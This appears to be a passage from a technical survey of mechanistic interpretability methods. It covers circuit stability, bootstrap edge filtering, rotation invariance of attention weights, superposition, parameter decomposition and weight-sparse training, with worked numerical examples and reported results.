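In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two lower frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits from the two higher bands reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits. Most of the models did not show the same asymmetry on a verb-agreement task.

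Makou and colleagues ran a control experiment to check whether the tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the model used different groups of components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and worked on each other's data, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

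These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the structure of the prompt, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence pattern, which could lead a model to use different components. Testing each template's circuit on the other templates would show how much of the low overlap reflects a difference in function.

### What this means for one edge

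If two connections are redundant with each other, a circuit may include either one. In the network with two interchangeable hidden units, a method that removes connections one at a time can delete the connection from h1 without changing the output, which makes the connection from h2 essential. If the method starts with h2, it keeps the connection from h1. The two circuits have no hidden-unit connection in common, but each reproduces the output. The effect of removing either connection alone is always 0, so the instability comes entirely from selecting which connection to keep.

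A circuit is one set of edges that works, so it may include edges the model doesn't need and omit edges that are important. An edge that appears in half of all circuits may have a score near the cutoff, or it may have a substitute. If two edges each appear in half of the circuits but never together, substitution is the more likely explanation. Removing them separately and then together would test this.

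The test must also keep only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. When Makou and colleagues evaluated the core common to all five conditions in this way, accuracy in Pythia-1.4b was 85 percentage points higher than with only the selected edges. A circuit can therefore seem to work because of edges that the method did not select.

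### Stability across pruning settings

One remedy is to record how often each edge survives. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same graph with several combinations of thresholds and calculates

stability = number of settings that keep the edge / number of settings

Edges with a stability of 1 form the core, those with at least 0.5 but less than 1 are "contingent", and those below 0.5 count as noise. For example, an edge that survives seven of nine settings is contingent. Each graph describes a single prompt in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B, and the nodes are mostly learned features rather than attention heads.

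The choice of settings matters because if each setting is strictly tighter than the last, the tightest one alone determines the core. Parekh avoids this by combining strict thresholds for nodes with lenient ones for edges, and vice versa. With nine such settings, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. The core was about 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined.

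Parekh tested the core on 20 prompts by replacing the activations of its nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This shifted the logits towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. The core therefore contains nodes that affect the output, but stability is a poor guide to how much an edge matters, because the rank correlation between stability and the effect of ablation was only 0.29 across edges.

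The method also tests only the stability of the selection step. It does not resample the prompts, and all the settings start from the same scores, so an edge with a badly wrong score can be selected under every setting. When several edges can do the same job, requiring an edge to appear under every setting may exclude them all. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five of Makou and colleagues' conditions recovered only 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy, while edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

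### Bootstrap filtering

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resample the data instead and remove edges with unreliable scores. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the recipient task had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. For each edge, the filter calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores over τ bootstrap resamples. It then forms the interval

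μ ± 1.96 · σ / √τ

and keeps the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a chosen threshold on one side.

This interval is too narrow. The score from each resample is already an average over a whole dataset, so the standard deviation across resamples estimates the standard error of that average. Dividing it by √τ instead measures how precisely τ resamples determine the bootstrap mean. The correct interval is approximately μ ± 1.96σ.

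For example, if an edge has a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation across resamples of 0.08, the correct 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, and the sign is uncertain. With ten resamples, the filter's nominal 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15, so the edge looks reliably positive, but the interval's actual coverage is only about 46%. With 1,000 resamples of the same data, the interval would run from 0.095 to 0.105. Adding resamples therefore makes the filter more lenient, even without new data.

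The filter may still be useful as a rule of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues compared it with the usual greedy selection on the validation data of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A higher CPR is better, while a lower distance from perfect faithfulness is better:

| Model and task | CPR, greedy | CPR, filtered | Distance, greedy | Distance, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, recipient | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
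| Qwen-2.5, recipient | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, recipient | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Filtering improved CPR in all six cases but increased the distance in four, so it helped find edges that favour the correct answer but usually made the circuit match the full model less closely. When Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a different selection algorithm on the test data, CPR improved in four of six cases. They did not test whether filtered circuits overlap more on new data, which would be the most direct test of a method for removing unstable edges.

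### Voting over samples of images

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply resampling to image classifiers, although they score channels rather than single weights. They create 1,000 random subsets of the images in one ImageNet class, deleting each image with a probability of 0.6, and select the top channels for each subset. A channel enters the circuit if they select it for more than 95% of the subsets and stays out if they reject it for more than 95%. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the channel out.

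The vote guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that each definite decision would stay the same if a limited number of images were added, deleted or replaced. For a deletion probability p and a voting threshold t, this number is log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down. Here, log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. It covers only consistency, because a score that is wrong in the same way on every subset would still win every vote.

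In a ResNet-101, the voted circuits recognised 95% of the images of their own class using about 34% of the channels. Ordinary circuits reached at most 83%, with 70% of the channels. For the class "digital watch", the method abstained on channels that responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. But the accuracy figures include only images of the target class, so a circuit that labelled every image "digital watch" would score 100%. Some of the improvement over the full network, which scored 78%, may therefore come from a bias towards the target class.

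### Single weights in image classifiers

The results for edges in language models apply only partly to single weights in image classifiers. Selection instability can affect any ranking with close scores, but approximation error depends on the layer. The last layer has no approximation error if researchers score each connection by its message, because the message is exactly the effect of deleting that connection.

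Sampling variance in the last layer comes only from the activation of the source unit. If a unit's activation has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 over images of a class, a connection of weight 0.2 carries a message with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.5 for both the activation and the message, and it would be the same for any other nonzero weight. The ratios in GPT-2 small do not predict this ratio in an image classifier. Deeper layers can have all three kinds of variation, and individual weights can be unstable even when the edge between components is stable. In Pythia-160M, for example, rewording a prompt made the sign of most weights' gradients almost random.

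Several studies compare sets of individual weights but retrain the network each time, so the weights themselves also change. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) starts each run from the same initial weights and changes only the order of the training data. This alone changes which weights pruning by size removes, including in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), networks trained on different selections of examples kept sharply different weights, though the overlap was well above the 0.026 expected by chance when 5% of the weights remain. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) likewise found overlaps nearly always statistically distinguishable from chance when the runs shared some of their randomness.

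Other experiments keep the network fixed but don't score individual connections in a trained network. *SNIP* (2018) varies the number of images used for scoring and checks which connections the method prunes, but it scores them before training. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses trained networks and finds that five to ten examples are enough for a consistent selection by relevance. However, it selects whole neurons, in small networks trained on toy data.

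The closest measurement of how scores for single weights vary in a fixed, trained network comes from an image generator. *Finding DoRI* (2025) looks for the weights that cause a diffusion model to reproduce a memorised training image. One method it tests, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the size of the activations it receives. The paper constructs several inputs that all produce the same image and compares the weights selected for each pair of inputs. In most layers, the overlap was below 0.6, about as low as for inputs that produce different images, so the selected weights were not specific to the image.

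*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) used Wanda to remove half of LLaMA-7B's weights in five separate runs, each with a different random sample of text. Perplexity averaged 7.25, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This stable performance does not show that the same weights survived each time. The kind of text can matter much more than the random sample. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that changing the source of the text changed the benchmark score of a pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B by up to 4.44 points with Wanda and up to 18.79 points with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights.

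A direct test would take little computation in the last layer. Researchers could record the source activations for all images of a class, resample the images, average each connection's message again, and count how often the same connection ranks first. Suppose the top two connections have true average messages of 0.60 and 0.58, each with an independent standard deviation of 0.3 over images. With 50 images, the stronger connection would rank first in only about 63% of samples. With 5,000 images, the number in each CIFAR-10 training class, it would almost always rank first. The specific class association score may need more images than this, because a few ambiguous images can dominate its gradient sum.

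## Whether a single weight is the right unit

A score for a single connection can be accurate and stable but still depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. In some parts of a network, infinitely many sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and a connection that matters a lot in one set may matter little in another. A single weight can also serve several purposes. Some researchers therefore attribute outputs to patterns across many weights, while others train networks with few weights so that each connection is easier to interpret. Single weights are still a sensible unit for pruning and editing, and for attribution in the last layer of many image classifiers.

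### Rotating the weights of an attention head

An attention head moves information between positions with two matrices. The value matrix W_V turns the vector at each position into a shorter one. The head averages these shorter vectors, using its attention weights, and the output matrix W_O turns the average into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. No activation function comes between the two matrices, and averaging only multiplies each vector by a number. For given attention weights, the result therefore depends only on the product W_O W_V. If R is a rotation and Rᵀ is its inverse, then

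W_O W_V = (W_O Rᵀ)(R W_V)

If R is a rotation matrix, replacing an attention head's value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, with R W_V and W_O Rᵀ can change almost every weight in both without changing the function the head computes. Any invertible matrix and its inverse would also work in place of R and Rᵀ.

Consider a head with one input, one output and two inner coordinates. In the original version, the whole signal passes through the first coordinate, with weights of 1 and 1. Rotating the inner coordinates by 45 degrees splits this path in two:

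| Version | Weights into the coordinates | Weights out of the coordinates | Contributions of the two paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Another invertible change | 3, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, −2 |

With an input of 1, the output is 1 in all three versions. Deleting the connection into the first coordinate lowers the output by 1 in the original, by 0.5 after the rotation and by 3 in the last version. Gradient times weight gives the same three numbers, so it passes the rescaling test but fails this one. Each number is correct for its own weights, but the function the network computes determines only the total of 1. Weight decay does not favour the original over the rotated version, because the squared weights add up to 2 in both.

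The residual stream of a transformer has much the same freedom, apart from limits that normalisation imposes, because components read from it and add to it through weight matrices.

A ReLU between the two matrices removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A change of coordinates M preserves the function for all signals only if ReLU(Mz) = M ReLU(z) for every z. The only invertible changes that meet this condition reorder the units, multiply each one by a positive number, or both. Reordering only renumbers the units, and rescaling doesn't change gradient times weight.

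### Superposition

A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as the presence of a wheel. It does this by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. For example, two hidden coordinates can hold three features at angles of 120 degrees. A ReLU unit with incoming weights of −0.5 and 0.87 then detects feature 2:

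| Feature present | Hidden activations | Message through weight −0.5 | Message through weight 0.87 | Input sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.87 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

The unit responds only to feature 2, because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Yet the connection with weight −0.5 carries a signal for all three features. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the input sum is 0.5 instead of 1.

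Expressing the weights as links between features only partly solves the problem. In the example, feature 1 has a link of −0.5 to the detector for feature 2 only because their directions overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such links interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The same group had earlier observed that many links between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A large weight between two features is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the link.

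Researchers dispute how much superposition affects real neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

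This is encouraging for scoring whole neurons, whose activation function fixes their coordinates. It is weaker evidence for scoring individual weights, because a neuron can have a clear role even if none of its thousands of incoming weights has one individually. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Splitting the weights into components

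Parameter decomposition looks for patterns of weights that work together. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition splits a network's weights into components and trains them to meet three goals. The components should add up to the original weights, few of them should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple, spanning few layers and few directions within each layer. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output, keeps only the components with the largest estimated effects, and trains their sum to reproduce the original network's output.

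A component's score can stay the same under the rotation that changes the scores of single weights. In the small attention head, the two weights into the inner coordinates form one component, whose score is the sum of each weight times its gradient. That sum is 1 + 0 in the original, 0.5 + 0.5 after the rotation and 3 − 2 in the last version, so the component scores 1 in all three versions.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One model represents 5 features in 2 dimensions and another represents 40 in 10, and each feature should have its own component. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), but were only 0.89 and 0.94 times the correct size. Singular value decomposition could not have found these components, because it gives at most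 2 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. In a third model, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function. It also worked, with more errors, when the neurons were spread over two layers.

The method is impractical for large networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Users also have to guess how many components each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output:

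W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A small network predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each of these subcomponents on each input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g_c and 1. Training keeps the output close to the original, while a penalty, the sum of g_c^p, lowers the importances. A subcomponent can therefore have an importance of 0 only if the output stays close to the original no matter how much of the subcomponent is removed.

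The two-unit network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) with both units at 1, shows how the method handles redundancy. If each connection is a separate component, multiplied by m1 or m2, the output is the smaller of 1 and m1 + m2. It stays at 1 under all permitted multipliers only if the two importances sum to at least 1. Importances of 1 and 0 are enough, and so are 0.5 and 0.5. With p = 2, the penalty is 1 for the unequal pair and 0.5 for the equal pair, but with p = 0.5, the penalties are 1 and 1.41. The method detects that the connections matter jointly, but the choice of p determines how it divides the credit between them.

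On the toy models with 5 and 40 features, the new method recovered the directions perfectly and the sizes to within about 1%. In the model with 100 functions, the older method had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function, but the new one found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the older result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. They had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, so even a toy model does not always provide a clear standard for judging a method.

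*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed the 28 million outside the embeddings. Its method also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, because random removal can miss harmful combinations. If one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both should count as important.

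The decomposition has about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at each position in the text. The original model's cross-entropy loss is 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the subcomponents intact and 2.94 with only the important ones. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The search for harmful combinations also succeeds if it runs long enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Some supposedly unimportant subcomponents must therefore matter in combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used them all at every position.

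Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply decomposition to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. They point out that a set of weights can be decomposed in more than one way, and they narrow the choice by tying each component to features that it reads or writes. Components avoid the arbitrary coordinates of single weights, but researchers must choose how to decompose the weights.

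### Training with few weights

Weight-sparse training makes connections easier to interpret. The original version of the small attention head has two nonzero weights and the rotated version has four, so a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the original. Gao and colleagues impose such a limit by keeping the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They tighten the limit gradually, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in their sparsest models.

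On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The sparse circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in this small circuit, most of their connections do something other than this task.

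A circuit for counting nested brackets gave a stronger test. Its weights showed that the model averages a bracket signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did have this effect, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistakes.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Some neurons still take part in several tasks, and circuits can differ between prompt templates.

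To find out how many individual weights have a simple role, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write a rule for where in the text each of their single-weight deletions mattered. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, but only by 0.0002 if the weight stays in place wherever the rule applies. The rule then accounts for 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75%, its opposite for no more than 25%, and it could apply to no more than half of the text. The percentages of nonzero weights that reliably passed on new text were:

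| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short rule describing when they matter. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the test for having one. Even then, the rule doesn't show what the weight does.

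Deleting weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning vision transformers trained on ImageNet did not produce simpler circuits for individual classes. The paper suggests that, for its circuits to be simpler, a network has to organise its computation around sparse connections while it learns.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each matrix of a trained model as the product of two sparse matrices, which creates new inner units with few connections. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, they also tried two exact factorisations with dense factors. Circuits built from these needed more connections to have the same effect, so a circuit's apparent size depends on how one factorises the matrix.

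They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. After further training, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens and the training from scratch used 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes GPT-2's original training data. The method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B when they replaced one matrix at a time.

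Weight-sparse training has also been used on larger networks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. But at most 90% of the weights were zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero, a far larger share than 1 in 1,000. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

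### Where single weights are the right unit

Pruning and editing act on the weights a network actually has, so for these purposes it doesn't matter that a connection would get a different score in a rotated network. Components are less convenient for pruning and editing, because removing one rank-one component from an MLP matrix in the 67-million-parameter model can change all of the matrix's 2.4 million weights.

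Connections in the last layer of a convolutional classifier also have a fixed meaning. The labels determine which class each output unit represents, and the ReLU before the layer fixes the source units, apart from their order and scale. A source unit may still respond to several features, but its connection to "boat" makes a definite contribution, called the message, that does not depend on the unit's scale.

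In vision transformers, the last layer usually reads the residual stream with no ReLU in between, so rotating the stream would spread one source coordinate over many others without changing any prediction. The single-weight edit that Hakemi and colleagues applied to ViT-B/16 can still work, but the connection it changes has a less definite meaning than one in a ResNet-50.
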